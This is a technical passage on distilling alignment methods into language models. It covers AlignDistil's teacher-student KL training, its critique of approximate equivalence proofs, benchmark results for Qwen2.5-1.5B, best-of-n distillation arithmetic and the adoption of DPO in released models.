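If steering works well but takes too much compute, a developer can train a model to reproduce its results. *AlignDistil* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for mixtures like DeRa's. In its basic form, the teacher combines the logits of a DPO model and the reference model exactly as DeRa does. A student model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token by minimising the KL divergence at each position. After training, the developer only needs to run the student.

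Zhang and colleagues present a proof that this token-by-token training is equivalent to RLHF with DPO's implicit reward. Their proof treats a rescaling term at each token as a constant and drops it. But the term depends on the prefix, so the student can change the term's average by generating different prefixes. The equivalence is therefore only approximate, for the same reason that DeRa is, unless the teacher is the DPO model itself. RAM's claim to sample exactly from the product of its two models fails in the same way. Its proof replaces a sum over whole responses with a product of separate sums over tokens, which is valid only if the later sums do not depend on the earlier tokens.

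The full version of AlignDistil moves further from the original target. It trains a second DPO model on the same pairs with the labels reversed, so that this model learns to prefer the worse responses. The teacher's logits are

z_DPO + α(z_DPO − z_reverse),

where α sets how far the teacher moves away from the reversed model. If both DPO models were exact, the reversed one would have a tilt of exp(−r/β). At the level of whole responses, the teacher's tilt would then be 1 + 2α times as strong as the DPO model's, or three times as strong at α = 1. AlignDistil also varies α from token to token, with larger values where the two DPO models disagree more. The result no longer corresponds to a single β.

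It does produce better benchmark scores. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct after training on UltraFeedback, with a larger Qwen model as judge.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected win rate, % | Arena-Hard win rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.6 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 14.4 | 17.1 |
| PPO | 18.1 | 15.9 |
| AlignDistil, existing responses | 21.2 | 24.1 |
| AlignDistil, fresh responses | 19.5 | 24.0 |

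Existing responses worked about as well as fresh ones, so training can skip generation, which saves compute. With an older Qwen model, fresh responses worked slightly better.

Part of the improvement comes from a better reward. On test pairs from UltraFeedback, the difference between the two DPO models identified the preferred response 71.3% of the time, compared with 71.2% for an explicit reward model and 69.5% for ordinary DPO. With fresh responses, replacing the ordinary DPO reward with this difference raised the AlpacaEval score from 16.5% to 19.5%.

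In tests with a fixed α, strengthening the tilt by raising α from 1 to 2 increased the win rate from 18.4% to 25.2%, but responses became almost twice as long and the divergence from the DPO model rose from 10 to 35. Letting α vary kept responses close to the shorter length, with a win rate of 21.2%. Zhang and colleagues tested only models with about 1.5 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

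A model can learn to imitate best-of-n in a similar way. The simplest method draws n responses to each training prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, and fine-tunes the model on the responses kept. With enough data, the ordinary supervised loss is lowest when the model reproduces the best-of-n distribution. Training requires generating many extra responses, but the trained model then needs only one per request instead of n. For large n, the number of responses saved matches the number generated for training after about as many requests as there were training prompts.

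Fine-tuning on best-of-n winners discards the other n − 1 responses, while reward distillation can use them all. If no two responses have the same reward, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at reward quantile u by about n u^(n−1). The target for the difference between two responses' log-ratios is therefore (n−1)(log u1 − log u2), which can replace the reward difference in the squared loss. With both methods, the model learns the best-of-n distribution, which can differ considerably from π*.

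Developers can also combine selection with a model trained in this way. If a response from the reference model has probability F of scoring no higher than some level, the best of n responses has probability F^n. For a model that imitates best-of-n perfectly, the best of m responses has probability F^(nm). Choosing the best of 4 responses from a model that has perfectly learned best-of-8 is therefore the same as best-of-32 from the reference model, but requires generating 4 responses instead of 32.

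### Use in released models

DPO moved quickly from research into released models, with early examples including Zephyr-7B, Llama 3 and OLMo. Zephyr's developers published versions of the model from before and after DPO, which allowed outside researchers to test DeRa on it. Ready-made software also makes DPO easy to try. Zhang and colleagues ran DPO, PPO and the other methods in their comparison with OpenRLHF, an open-source toolkit. These examples date from 2023 to 2025, so they show that DPO spread early but not how widely it is used at the end of 2026 compared with the other methods.
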